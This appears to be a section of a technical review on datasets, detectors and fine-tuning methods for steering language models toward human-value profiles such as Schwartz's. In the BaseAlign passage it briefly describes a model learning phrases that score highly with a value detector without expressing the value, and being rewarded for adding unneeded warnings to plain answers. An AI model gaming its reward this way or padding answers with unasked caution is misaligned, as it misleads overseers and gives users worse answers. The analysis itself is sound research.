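The finding that 25% of personal-advice requests contain a tension is based on few cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17% to 35%. The 23 messages make up only about one in 435 messages in the whole sample.

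Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider the estimate conservative, because tensions can also arise in other tasks or later in a conversation. But their definition could make it too high. They counted a tension whenever two values from different higher-order groups were central to a request, even though two such values can support the same choice. For example, the Chinese argument about protecting one's privacy online appeals to both self-direction and security without conflict. Some of the 23 requests may therefore not be dilemmas. All these judgements also came from one small model, and a few errors would noticeably change the percentage.

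### Answer pairs made from arguments

Abootorabi and colleagues needed many more contrastive pairs to compute steering vectors, so they assembled 26,428 records, each with a question, one of the 20 value categories, a positive answer and a negative answer. All but 911 come from the 2023 argument corpus. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its premise as the positive answer, so people wrote these answers and crowdworkers labelled them. Gemma-4, one of Google's open models, generated the negative answers.

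One argument can produce several records, because it usually appeals to several values. The privacy argument, for example, could serve as the positive answer for self-direction, security and conformity. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore describe a steering vector built from these data as an aggregate direction, which may contain more than the target value.

They also describe the negative answers as value-neutral, but the prompts they gave Gemma-4 ask for counter-arguments. Depending on the prompt, the answer objects that:

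- the proposal is impractical or too expensive;
- its factual claims are wrong;
- a similar policy had the opposite result elsewhere;
- it would have serious side effects;
- existing institutions already deal with the problem better;
- the appeal to the value is invalid or out of place.

If one answer argues that austerity will help reduce a country's deficit, the negative answer might be that spending cuts would shrink the economy and reduce tax revenue. The two answers appeal to different values, but they also differ in whether they support austerity. A steering vector made from many such pairs could therefore partly represent agreement with a proposal. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all twenty vectors before comparing them with Schwartz's circle, which should remove much of what the vectors have in common. A vector used without this step would keep that shared component.

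The two answers in each pair also have different authors, one human and the other Gemma-4. The human answers average 22.2 tokens (words or parts of words) and Gemma-4's average 26.8, and they probably differ in style too. As a check, Abootorabi and colleagues had Gemma-4 paraphrase the questions and both answers, and their main comparison between steering methods came out the same way.

The other 911 records come from ValueBench, a benchmark made from 44 psychological questionnaires. Its items cover far more than Schwartz's values, so Abootorabi and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to match each item to the closest Schwartz value and kept only the clear matches. If an item had only one answer, a Qwen model wrote the other.

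Gemma-4 also filtered out poor records, including ones it had written itself. Abootorabi and colleagues examined 100 generated answers by hand, five for each value, and judged 89 to be valid. Most of the faulty ones either still expressed the value they were supposed to avoid or were too similar to the human answer. If the same rate held throughout, about 2,900 of the records would be faulty. Five answers per value are too few to show whether some values are much worse than others.

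### From rankings to intensities

A text can support a value weakly or strongly, and three-way labels do not record the difference. Kim and colleagues, at Seoul National University, asked several models to score texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it) and found the scores unreliable. The models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value for 48% of the texts (the sign-flip rate). Rewording the prompt changed a score by 3.6 points on average.

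Kim and colleagues found that models agree better when asked which of two texts supports a value more, and used such comparisons to build the VALUEFLOW database. It covers the ten original Schwartz values plus face and humility, along with categories from three other theories of morality, duties and rights. For each value, they collected 10,000 existing texts, taking those for Schwartz's values from ValueNet and the argument corpora. They then gave a model the value's definition and usually two texts at a time, and asked it to rank the texts. Each text appeared in several comparisons against different texts.

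A statistical model called Plackett–Luce turns these results into scores. It assumes that each text $i$ has a hidden strength $\theta_i$, and that the stronger text usually wins. For two texts, the probability that $a$ ranks above $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a} + e^{\theta_b}}$$

If $a$ has a strength of 1 and $b$ a strength of 0, then $a$ should win about 73% of the time. If the gap is 2, it should win about 88% of the time. Chess ratings work on much the same principle. For a longer list, the model applies the rule repeatedly, to the text in first place against all the others, then to the text in second place against those below it, and so on:

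$$P(\pi \mid \theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_j}}}{\sum_{l=j}^{k} e^{\theta_{\pi_l}}}$$

where $\pi_j$ is the text in position $j$ of a list of $k$ texts. A program searches for the strengths that make all the observed rankings most probable, and Kim and colleagues rescale the result to run from −10 to +10. Seven language models then look for implausible scores, and people review any score that at least two of the models flag.

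Adding 5 to every text's strength score would leave the differences between texts unchanged, and therefore the predicted rankings too. The rankings can show that one text supports security more than another, but not which score separates support from opposition. That zero point has to come from the rescaling. Kim and colleagues also fit each value separately and warn that scores for different values do not share a common scale. A text that scores 6 for both security and hedonism doesn't necessarily express them equally strongly.

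Rare values are another difficulty. Kim and colleagues count only about 22,000 different texts in their two sources for Schwartz's values combined. To get 10,000 for humility, they must have included many texts that have little to do with it. When two texts are both irrelevant to humility, there is no good answer to which supports it more, but the model will still choose one.

The database can also be used to score new text, including the answers in VALUEFLOW's own steering test. A judge model ranks the new answer among five database texts whose known scores are spread across the scale. It does this three times with different texts. The Plackett–Luce model keeps the known scores fixed and finds the score that best explains the new answer's rankings. An answer that usually ranks between a text at −4 and a text at +3 will get a score between those values.

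Ranking reduced the sign-flip rate from 48% to 29% and brought the scores closer to human judgement. When Kim and colleagues compared pairs of texts from ValueNet, ranking agreed with the human labels on the order 84.2% of the time, and direct scoring 77.4%. In a separate study with 25 human evaluators, the database's scores differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four individual models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points.

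Some of this improvement may come from using more judgements per text, and averaging many direct scores would probably help too. A sign-flip rate of 29% is still high, since the sign is the most basic part of a polarity label.

### The five datasets compared

| Dataset | Unit labelled | Number of values | Type of label | Labeller | Size | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | Short everyday scenario paired with one value | 10 | Polarity: positive, negative or unrelated | Crowdworkers | 21,374 entries | In use by other teams, including Kim and colleagues |
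| FULCRA | Model's answer to a question | 10 (from 58 specific items) | Polarity: −1, 0 or +1 for each value | GPT-4, with human corrections | About 5,000 answers | Preprint promised release on a project website |
| Value-tension scenarios | Each side of an advice dilemma | 19 | Expression of the value: 0, 0.5 or 1 | Three GPT models | 1,501 scenarios | Public, with prompts and code |
| Contrastive records of Abootorabi and colleagues | Question with a positive and a negative answer | 20 | Target value of the pair | Crowdworkers for most positive answers; models for the rest | 26,428 records | Public, with code |
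| VALUEFLOW database | Existing text paired with one value | 12 from Schwartz, plus other theories | Intensity from −10 to +10 | Language models, with human review of flagged scores | 10,000 texts per value | Released for research only |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh could not release the survey profiles they used alongside their scenarios, because the participants had not consented to it.

### When models write both the scenario and the labels

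Language models can generate text about values that people seldom mention, such as humility. Poole and Jahanbakhsh could generate as many scenarios about humility as they liked, each with an opposing side. They could also publish the scenarios freely because no newspaper owns the text.

Machine labelling is also much cheaper. Judging by their average pace, crowdworkers took about 700 hours to label the 2022 argument corpus. Poole and Jahanbakhsh put the cost of their computational experiments at roughly $900.

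The main drawback is the lack of an independent check on what the labels mean. GPT models wrote the value-tension scenarios and GPT models labelled them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then dropped the cases in which the label did not match the intended one, so the remaining labels are bound to look clear. They show that these models can recognise what a similar model was asked to write, but people might read the text differently. Such a filter also tends to remove ambiguous text, like the school-bus sentence that two ValuesML annotators disagreed about, although real users will write plenty of it.

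All three judges come from OpenAI and may make the same errors, so using three helps less than it seems to. GPT-4o-mini, which helped write the scenarios, also rates the steered models' answers in the experiments. If it misinterpreted "face", the error could pass unnoticed from the training data into the test.

Machine-written scenarios may also be too tidy. Poole and Jahanbakhsh print three in full, and all three end with the same question: "How should I think about what matters most here?" Each narrator sets out both sides fairly. People who ask for advice often tell only their own side, or haven't noticed that two things they care about are in conflict. A model could learn to handle a dilemma that is laid out for it and still miss one in an ordinary complaint about a sister. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that their results may not carry over to the full range of real requests.

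It helps to divide the work among different models and people. Kim and colleagues had models compare existing texts, many of them written by people, so at least the wording does not come from the labeller. Abootorabi and colleagues used different models at different stages of construction, and did not steer any of the models that had written the data. Even with these precautions, people still need to label a sample without first seeing the model's labels, as the three psychologists did for 200 of FULCRA's answers. For the value-tension scenarios, this sample should include some of the discarded ones, since people and models seem most likely to disagree about those.

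## How reliably people and models read values in text

Researchers who steer a model usually need value labels for the training examples and a detector to label the steered model's answers. The reliability of these labels depends on how well people agree about the values in a text and how closely detectors match people's judgments.

### Disagreement between people

One argument in the 2023 corpus favours a multi-party political system because it would bring new ideas forward. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues discuss two real annotations of this argument, by annotators they call Alice and Bob. Alice chose universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal opportunity. Bob chose achievement and personal security, perhaps because such a system solves problems more effectively. Neither misread the argument, which doesn't explain why new ideas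 are good and so leaves each reader to supply a reason.

Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to predict, from an argument alone, whether annotators would disagree about a value. They used eight common values and the original labels of the four annotators whose work overlapped most. A fine-tuned Llama model reached an F1 of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. Careless mistakes would be hard to predict from the text, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the arguments themselves.

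Annotators mostly disagree about a value when it is at least plausible. For example, personal security is more likely to come up in an argument about hospital waiting lists than in one about school uniforms. A model could therefore do well just by learning when a value is plausible, so a good result doesn't prove that both sides of each disagreement are right.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, studied 1,000 short Russian texts about concrete situations. Twelve annotators received definitions and examples of Schwartz's ten values, and two of them labelled each text with its most prominent value, making 2,000 judgments. The two people chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. The texts were spread evenly over the ten values, so chance agreement is about 10%, which gives

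$$\kappa = \frac{0.624 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} \approx 0.58$$

Each text also had a reference label, which two language models had both assigned beforehand. People matched this label in 78.1% of their judgments, for a kappa of 0.756. They agreed more with the label than with each other because two people can disagree whenever either one departs from it. If each person independently matches the label 78.1% of the time, both will match it on $0.781^2$, or 61%, of the texts, and the actual figure was 61.1%.

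The same arithmetic gives a rough test of whether ambiguous texts caused the disagreement. If they did, both annotators should have rejected the reference label on the same texts more often than chance would predict. They both rejected it on 5.0% of texts, compared with 4.8% expected by chance. The disagreement therefore looks more like the result of scattered slips or personal habits, although pairing careful annotators with careless ones could hide the effect of ambiguity.

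Chetvergov and colleagues instead attribute much of the disagreement to closely related values that allow more than one plausible reading. But they kept only texts on which both models agreed, and of those only the 100 highest-scoring for each value, which must have removed many ambiguous cases. Ambiguity probably causes more of the disagreement in ordinary text than in their sample.

Requiring annotators to choose one value also creates disagreement. Two people might both see tradition and hedonism in a description of a village festival but pick different ones. The argument corpora avoid this problem by using a yes/no question for each value, but this requires many more judgments.

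### Competition results and later detectors

Two competitions shaped research on value detectors. The first, held at the SemEval workshop on language processing in 2023, used the argument corpus. The second, ValueEval'24, was held in 2024 and used sentences from ValuesML. Entrants typically fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and DeBERTa, which convert text into numbers that a classifier uses to label it.

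The best official run on the English version of the 2024 data had a macro F1 of about 0.28. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the nineteen values, so humility, which is far rarer, counts as much as societal security.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, rebuilt the main part of that detector, which Yeste had helped to design, and looked for ways to improve it. A detector gives each value a probability, and developers usually count the value as present if its probability is at least 0.5. Probabilities for rare values seldom get that high, so the detector misses many real cases. Lowering the threshold to about 0.3, based on separate validation data, was one of the simplest changes and the most effective. It raised macro F1 from 0.282 to 0.315 without retraining. Averaging three detectors gave the highest score, 0.332.

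About half of the sentences express no value. Detecting whether a sentence expresses any value, with an F1 of about 0.73, is much easier than naming the value. But using this detection step as a filter lowered the final score, because the next stage could not label values in sentences the filter had wrongly removed.

The ValuesML annotators read whole texts, while most detectors are given only one sentence. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso tested whether giving detectors more of the document would improve their results. They also gave detectors short passages from a collection of 58 value definitions, annotation guidelines and comparisons between values. The table combines results from both studies. The base detectors differ, so scores can be compared only within a row.

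| Change | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Lower decision threshold | 0.282 | 0.315 |
| Average of three detectors instead of the best one | 0.320 | 0.332 |
| Counts of psychologically relevant words | 0.315 | 0.320 (within random variation) |
| Filter for sentences with no value | 0.316 | 0.302 |
| Whole document (up to a length limit) instead of one sentence | 0.260 | 0.285 |
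| Value definitions and guidance added to the document | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| Larger encoder, with the document | 0.285 | 0.280 |
| Whole document for Qwen2.5-72B, without task training | 0.215 | 0.171 |

The definitions helped different models for different reasons. The trained encoder scored almost as well with two random passages from them (0.311) as with two relevant ones (0.314), so it seems to benefit from any description of the values. Gemma, a general-purpose model not trained on the task, needed relevant passages. This suggests that anyone prompting a model to detect values should choose definitions that fit the text.

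General-purpose models with 12 to 123 billion parameters scored at most 0.241 in that study, while the best encoder, with 184 million, scored 0.314. However, the encoder was trained on labels from the same corpus and could learn the annotators' habits, whereas the larger models received no labelled examples. The larger models also date from 2024 or 2025, so these results don't show how well the newest models could do.

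Disagreement between annotators also limits how well a detector can score. The ValuesML annotators agreed only moderately on the nineteen values, so some of a detector's "errors" are readings that another annotator would have accepted. A steered model's answers may be easier to label than news sentences, since they are often longer and express the target value more openly, but measuring the difference would require a test on such answers.

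### The hardest values to detect

Rare values are generally harder to detect. Yeste and Rosso report that the detector with the lower threshold has an average F1 of 0.238 for the eight values that appear in under 2% of sentences, and 0.402 for the six that appear in over 4%.

Values are also easier to detect when writers express them in distinctive words. Universalism: nature, often expressed in words about climate and conservation, appears in only 2.0% of sentences but has the highest F1, 0.578. Tradition, with its words about religion and heritage, is rarer still but has the second-highest F1, 0.466. Self-direction in action is more common, at 3.5%, but scores only 0.218, probably because people can express independence in many ways. More examples might help with humility (0.021) but may help less with self-direction.

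Even with context, models detect the hardest values poorly. In Yeste and Rosso's context study, the best F1 from any model with any type of input was 0.179 for humility, 0.156 for self-direction in thought and 0.133 for interpersonal conformity. When a steering study reports a small change in one of these values, that change may be mostly noise.

Combining the values into broader groups makes the task easier, but less so than one might expect. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, trained detectors for opposing parts of the circle. Scores are averages over the two sides:

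| Opposing groups | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Growth and self-protection | 0.58 |
| Social focus and personal focus | 0.57 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | 0.51 |
| Openness to change and conservation | 0.42 |

Growth combines openness with self-transcendence, and self-protection combines conservation with self-enhancement. In the hardest pair, the detector scored 0.50 for conservation and 0.34 for openness, which is much rarer in the corpus. Any study that measures a shift from conservation to openness therefore measures conservation better than openness.

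According to the abstract, threshold tuning raised the score for social and personal focus from 0.41 to 0.57. In the detailed results, however, tuning raised the basic detector's score only to 0.43, and the models that scored 0.57 also used extra features, such as word lists. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. Each model also ran only once, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

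Yeste and Rosso also used the groups as gates, allowing the value detector to report a value only if the group detector had first found that value's group. Gating can remove false alarms, but it can't recover values that the value detector missed, and it loses correct detections whenever the group detector misses a group. It did not reliably improve detection.

### Confusion between neighbouring values

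Chetvergov and colleagues asked 21 models to rank the three most likely values for each Russian text. They excluded one model that often gave unusable answers. The other 20 put the reference value first 68.3% of the time and in the top three 89.2% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with the F1 scores above, because every text had exactly one correct value and all ten values were equally common.

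Of the models' 6,153 wrong first choices, 50.9% were next to the reference value on Schwartz's circle. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers reshuffled the wrong answers while preserving how often each model overused each value. Neighbouring values then made up 24.4% of the errors. Values opposite the reference value made up 6.4% of the real errors and 10.8% of the reshuffled ones.

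Many of these confusions go mainly in one direction:

| Reference value | Model's answer | Share of texts | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

When models mistake universalism for benevolence, they typically treat concern for everyone as kindness towards particular people. They may also mistake a custom for obedience, or rule-following for a way of staying safe. The models received only the names of the values, so adding definitions might prevent some of these mistakes.

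The pattern of errors also varies by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B had fairly low rates of most of the common confusions. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families, so researchers have to check the particular model they will use for scoring.

Errors between neighbouring values can matter, because neighbours can belong to different higher-order groups. For example, models sometimes label protective security measures as power, which moves a text from conservation to self-enhancement. Of all the errors, 55.5% were between higher-order groups. Together, these errors made openness look 4.9 percentage points more common than it was, and conservation 3.0 points less common.

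The evidence from ValuesML is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Yeste and Rosso found almost no relationship between raw confusion counts and distance on the circle, because common values appear in many errors of every kind. After they corrected for this, the ten most confusable pairs were 3.3 steps apart on average, compared with 5.0 expected by chance.

If errors follow the circle, the circle might help to correct them. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tried this with a decoder, a program that chooses a set of values from the detector's probabilities. In simplified form, it chooses the set with the highest score:

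$$\text{score} = \sum_k u_k + 0.1N - 0.2O - 0.02(m-1)$$

Here $u_k$ is how far the detector's log-odds for value $k$, $\log(p/(1-p))$, exceed the threshold. $N$ is a bonus for values that are close on the circle, $O$ is the number of opposite pairs, and $m$ is the number of values in the set.

Suppose the score for societal security exceeds its threshold by 0.5 and the score for self-direction in action exceeds its own by 0.1. An ordinary detector would report both values. The decoder gives the pair 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.38, which is less than the 0.5 for security alone, so it drops self-direction. That would be a mistake for the Chinese argument about online privacy, which appeals to both.

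The decoder produced sets of values that fitted Schwartz's circle better, but using a random order of the values did not. The labels were no more accurate. F1 stayed about the same because Yeste and Rosso considered only settings that preserved it. Building the circle into training helped no more than building in a random order. A detector with this decoder would also be a poor test of whether a steered model follows the circle, because the decoder already favours sets of values that fit it.

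### Language models as labellers

In the Russian study, Gemma-4-26B matched the reference label on 85.9% of texts, while people matched it in 78.1% of their judgments. But language models had chosen the reference labels, so Gemma's score may partly reflect tendencies that language models share. A fairer test would compare a model and one annotator with the consensus of several other people.

A model could predict the consensus better than a typical person and still misjudge an individual reader. Suppose ten people read the argument for a multi-party system, and six see universalism while four, including Bob, see achievement. A model that answers "universalism" matches the majority, whereas a randomly chosen reader does so only 60% of the time. The model is still wrong about Bob and the other three. This may be acceptable in a study of party manifestos, but it is a problem for a chatbot that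 is supposed to answer according to Bob's values.

Predicting how individuals will read a text appears to be difficult. Homayounirad and colleagues trained a separate model on each annotator's labels and used the models' predictions to infer where the annotators would disagree. F1 was only 0.36, far below the 0.80 they achieved by predicting disagreement directly. (The comparison favours the direct method, because they could balance its training data and not that of the individual models.)

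Language models also disagree with one another. When building their dataset, Chetvergov and colleagues used both GPT-4.1-mini and ValueLlama, a model specialised in values, to label 43,165 texts. The two models chose the same value for only 34% of them. Agreement was 58% on texts that ValueLlama labelled as power and 19% on those it labelled as stimulation. GPT-4.1-mini could also answer "none", which accounts for some of the disagreement. Even so, two steering studies that use different models as judges could easily reach different conclusions about the same answers.

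A model's score also depends on how the prompt is worded. Yeste and Rosso tried four prompt styles on four small open models, and Ministral 8B's F1 ranged from 0.087 to 0.177 depending on the prompt. Including a one-line definition of each value worked best for three of the four models. Researchers who use a model as a judge should therefore publish the exact prompt along with the model's name.

### How detector errors can distort steering results

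Suppose a researcher steers a model towards universalism and collects 1,000 answers before and 1,000 after. Answers that express universalism rise from 200 to 400, while those that express benevolence stay at 200. The detector makes errors at the average rates in the Russian study, so it recognises 47.5% of universalism texts and 81.8% of benevolence texts, and confuses the two at the rates in the table above. For simplicity, the example assumes that the detector never reports either value in the remaining answers.

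| Value | True count before | True count after | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 200 | 400 | 101 | 196 |
| Benevolence | 200 | 200 | 223 | 282 |

The detector shows an increase of 95 universalism answers, less than half the real increase of 200. It also shows 59 more benevolence answers, although benevolence has not changed. The researcher might mistake this false increase for an off-target effect, or even for evidence that the model follows Schwartz's theory, since neighbouring values should rise together.

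Detector error can also create an effect where none exists. If a share $p$ of the answers expresses a value, the detector reports a share

$$q = rp + f(1-p)$$

where $r$ is its recall and $f$ is its false-positive rate, the share of the other answers that it flags by mistake. If $r$ and $f$ stay constant, any change in $q$ equals the change in $p$ multiplied by $r-f$. A detector that is better than chance then makes the effect look smaller but doesn't reverse it.

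Steering can change the error rates, though, because it changes the model's wording. For example, 100 of 1,000 answers might uphold tradition both before and after steering, with the detector finding 60 of them each time. Before steering, the detector might also wrongly flag 18 of the other 900. If the steered model mentions festivals and heritage more often, without favouring tradition, false alarms might rise to 108. The detected total would then rise from 78 to 168, and steering would seem to have more than doubled the expression of tradition.

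Published error rates from another corpus can't correct for this. The researcher needs people to label random samples of answers from before and after steering, without knowing which are which. The samples should include answers the detector didn't flag, or nobody will find the cases it missed.

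## Fine-tuning on value labels

Value labels describe existing text, but fine-tuning needs examples of what a model should write. Researchers have addressed this by training models to endorse or reject labelled arguments, rewarding them when a value detector placed their answers close to a target, and teaching them to answer surveys as if they had different priorities.

### The Value Injection Method

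In 2023, Kang and colleagues introduced the Value Injection Method, to their knowledge the first attempt to give a language model a full set of human values. They applied it to LLaMA-7B, which is small and old by today's standards. The method trains the model on two tasks, argument generation and question answering, both built from the 2023 argument corpus.

One of their target profiles has these scores on the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 6: tradition 4.2, stimulation 3.4, security 3.1, conformity 2.9, power 2.8, hedonism 2.7, universalism 2.7, achievement 2.3, benevolence 2.1 and self-direction 2.1.

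In argument generation, the model learns which arguments someone with this profile would make. Kang and colleagues look up the target score of every value that an argument appeals to and take the lowest. The model learns to put "I would say" before the argument if that score is at least 3, and "I would not say" if it is lower.

For an argument that appeals to tradition and security, the group's lowest score is 3.1, so the model endorses it. If the argument also appeals to benevolence, the lowest score drops to 2.1 and the model rejects it, even though tradition is what this group cares about most. Kang and colleagues reason that people are unlikely to make an argument that relies on something they don't value. This seems too strict, because people often add a reason that matters little to them but might persuade someone else.

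The cut-off also discards most of the information in the profile, since a score of 3.1 has the same effect as 6, and 2.9 the same effect as 1. Ana's raw scores were 5.5 for self-direction and 4.0 for security, so her model would endorse arguments from either value. Ben's were 4.0 and 2.5, so his model would reject every argument from security, although his centred scores are the same as Ana's. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the best cut-off may vary between profiles.

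Question answering preserves the size of each score. The model reads an argument, names a value in it and chooses one of the PVQ's six answers. Tradition's 4.2 falls between two answers, so the training program picks 4 ("Somewhat like me") with a probability of 80% and 5 ("Like me") with a probability of 20%. Over many examples, the average comes out right:

$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 5 = 4.2$$

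The correct answer depends only on the value, whichever side the argument takes. Question answering therefore mainly trains the model to recognise values in arguments and to remember one number for each of the ten values.

### How closely the trained models matched their profiles

Kang and colleagues took their target profiles from the European Social Survey. They sorted 54,763 respondents from 28 countries into 100 clusters of people with similar values and averaged the scores in each cluster. They added the 28 national averages, making 128 profiles, and trained a separate model for each one with LoRA. All the profiles describe groups, so the results don't show how well the method would work for an individual.

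They measured success by normalized mean squared error. Both the model's scores and the target scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the error is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better. For comparison, they put the profile and a definition of each value in a prompt and gave it to untrained LLaMA-7B and to ChatGPT:

| Test | LLaMA, prompt only | ChatGPT, prompt only | Argument generation only | Question answering only | Both exercises |
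|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value survey (PVQ) | 0.189 | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.073 | 0.127 | 0.137 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| Opinions | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.174 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

The improvement is by far the largest on the survey. An error of 0.034 means that the model typically misses its target by about 0.9 points on the six-point scale, and an error of 0.189 means a miss of about 2.2 points. But the survey is similar to the question answering the model was trained on. Training only on argument generation, which is nothing like a questionnaire, barely improved the score.

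Kang and colleagues also had people compare arguments, using 40 profiles and two topics for each. Three graduate students who had studied Schwartz's theory saw one argument from a trained model and one from prompted LLaMA, and judged which better reflected the profile. They agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.54). The models trained on both argument generation and question answering won most often. Kang and colleagues conclude that training on argument generation alone was less effective here than training on question answering alone, which is odd because the test itself involved writing arguments.

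Fine-tuning brought almost no benefit on the behaviour test, which uses 500 ValueNet scenarios, 50 for each value, half of them positive and half negative. Kang and colleagues ask the model whether it would act the same way and count how often its answer upholds the value. The average error was 0.071 for the trained models and 0.073 for prompted LLaMA, and the improvement was statistically significant only for achievement and self-direction. Prompting did better on benevolence, hedonism and tradition.

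This test is also less about behaviour than its name suggests, because the "correct" rate is the target score rescaled, not a rate observed in people with these profiles. If 1 becomes 0 and 6 becomes 1, a benevolence score of 2.1 becomes 0.22. The model is then supposed to go against benevolence in 78% of the scenarios, which few people do, even those who rank benevolence last.

A model that always answered "agree" would uphold each value in exactly half of that value's scenarios. On the example profile, its error would be 0.033, less than half the trained models' average of 0.071. The comparison is rough because that average covers 128 different profiles, but it makes an error of 0.071 hard to take as evidence that a model can predict behaviour.

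The opinion test is more convincing because it compares the models' answers with those the same groups of people gave in other parts of the survey. It has 123 questions about trust, well-being, politics and democracy. Training reduced the average error from 0.137 to 0.099, and the improvement was significant for three of the four topics. On democracy, prompted LLaMA had the lower error, 0.072 against 0.140. ChatGPT often refused to answer, which makes its result hard to interpret.

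Training on argument generation alone did worse than prompting on both behaviour and opinions, possibly because of the all-or-nothing cut-off. Adding argument generation to question answering improved results on the survey but did not change the average error on opinions. Most of the method's gains therefore seem to come from training the model to give numerical ratings.

### Rewarding answers that come close to a target

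In BaseAlign, Yao and colleagues let the model write its own answer, have a value detector score it, and reward the model if the scores are close to a target. They trained the detector, which they call an evaluator, on FULCRA, their dataset of labelled answers to mostly dangerous questions.

The evaluator takes the definition of one value, a question and an answer, and outputs −1, 0 or +1. Running it once for each of the ten values produces a vector like those in FULCRA. The most accurate version, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, gave the right label 83.2% of the time.

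The average accuracy may overstate how well the evaluators identify values. Every evaluator tested was over 93% accurate on hedonism and stimulation, but these values seldom come up in FULCRA, so an evaluator could score almost as well by always answering 0. The Llama-2 evaluator was only 63.0% accurate on benevolence, which comes up often.

The target is a vector too. Yao and colleagues suggest that experts could choose it, that it could come from a national survey, or that users could fill in a questionnaire about their own values. The reward rises as the distance between the answer's vector and the target shrinks. A simple version adds up the differences over the ten values:

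$$R = -\sum_{v=1}^{10} |t_v - e_v|$$

where $t_v$ is the target for value $v$ and $e_v$ is the evaluator's score for the answer.

Suppose the target is +1 for security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and 0 for the other six values. FULCRA's warning against hiring a hitman supports the first three, so it differs from the target only on universalism, by 1, and gets a reward of −1. The list of hitmen's prices is off by 2 on security, 2 on conformity, and 1 each on benevolence, universalism and achievement, so it gets a reward of −7.

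Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with high rewards more likely. It limits how much each update can change the model. This method requires only questions for the model to answer and a detector to score the answers, whereas argument generation requires existing text that expresses the target profile.

However, because the reward depends on the detector, the model also learns from the detector's mistakes and may come to use phrases that score highly without expressing the value.

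A fixed target can also reward a model for bringing up values where they don't belong. If someone asks how long to boil an egg, a plain answer has a vector of zeros and, with the target above, gets a reward of −4. Adding a warning about scalding water could raise the reward to −3. A sensible version would count only the values relevant to the question.

To check their evaluator on real models, Yao and colleagues asked five chatbots 500 dangerous questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher than Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B on values such as security and benevolence, and the GPT models also came first and Vicuna last on two ordinary safety measures. The evaluator can apparently distinguish safer models from less safe ones, but this check didn't test whether it can distinguish tradition from conformity in harmless answers.

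The 2023 preprint only outlines the alignment step. In the 2024 conference version, Yao and colleagues report that BaseAlign aligned models better than other methods while using less data. Such work usually measures helpfulness and harmlessness, so these results are little evidence of whether BaseAlign could steer a model towards a value such as stimulation and away from one such as security.

### Learning the target from people's preferences

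*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) extends BaseAlign so that nobody has to choose the target. It uses preference data, which are pairs of answers with a note of which one people preferred. The target should be close to the values of the preferred answers and far from those of the rejected ones. For a single value, this means finding the score $x$ that minimises

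$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big( |x - w| - |x - l| \big)$$

where $w$ is the preferred answer's score on that value and $l$ is the rejected answer's score.

In two example pairs of answers scored on security, both preferred answers score 0.4, while the rejected ones score −0.2 and 0.9. At $x = 0.4$, the total distance is 0 to the preferred answers and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 to the rejected ones, so the sum is 0 − 1.1 = −1.1. At 0.9 the sum is −0.1, and at −0.2 it is +0.1. The graph of the sum is made of straight segments that meet only at the observed scores, so a program can find the best target by checking those scores. Here it picks 0.4, which has the lowest sum and lies between the careless answer (−0.2) and the overcautious one (0.9) that people rejected.

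The rest works as in BaseAlign, with PPO moving the model towards the target. The detector can score any named value, so the researchers could compare different lists of values. They report that a list built for language models produced better alignment than Schwartz's.

They judged alignment by how helpful and harmless the answers were. A list can do well on that test because it captures what people want from an assistant, which is not the same as what they want from life. Learning the target from pooled preferences also loses the main advantage of value profiles for personalisation, which is that different people can have different profiles.

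### Training on survey ratings

Training on arguments may be unnecessary if question answering produced most of the Value Injection Method's effect. *Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) trained models only on survey questions and single-digit answers, then looked for changes on other tasks.

They wrote their own survey of 594 first-person statements based on the narrow values of Kiesel and colleagues. One statement begins, "I believe that open and honest communication is key to building trust." They use various templates to ask the model to rate each statement from 1 to 6, for example by how much it motivates the model's actions.

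Nie and colleagues first had three models with seven or eight billion parameters (Falcon3, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3) rate every statement. To reduce a model's priority for security, for example, they then changed its ratings of all security statements to 1 and kept the rest. They fine-tuned the model on these ratings with LoRA, training a separate set of added weights for each value. They also trained a control model on the unchanged ratings, because training on a survey could change a model's behaviour whatever the answers are.

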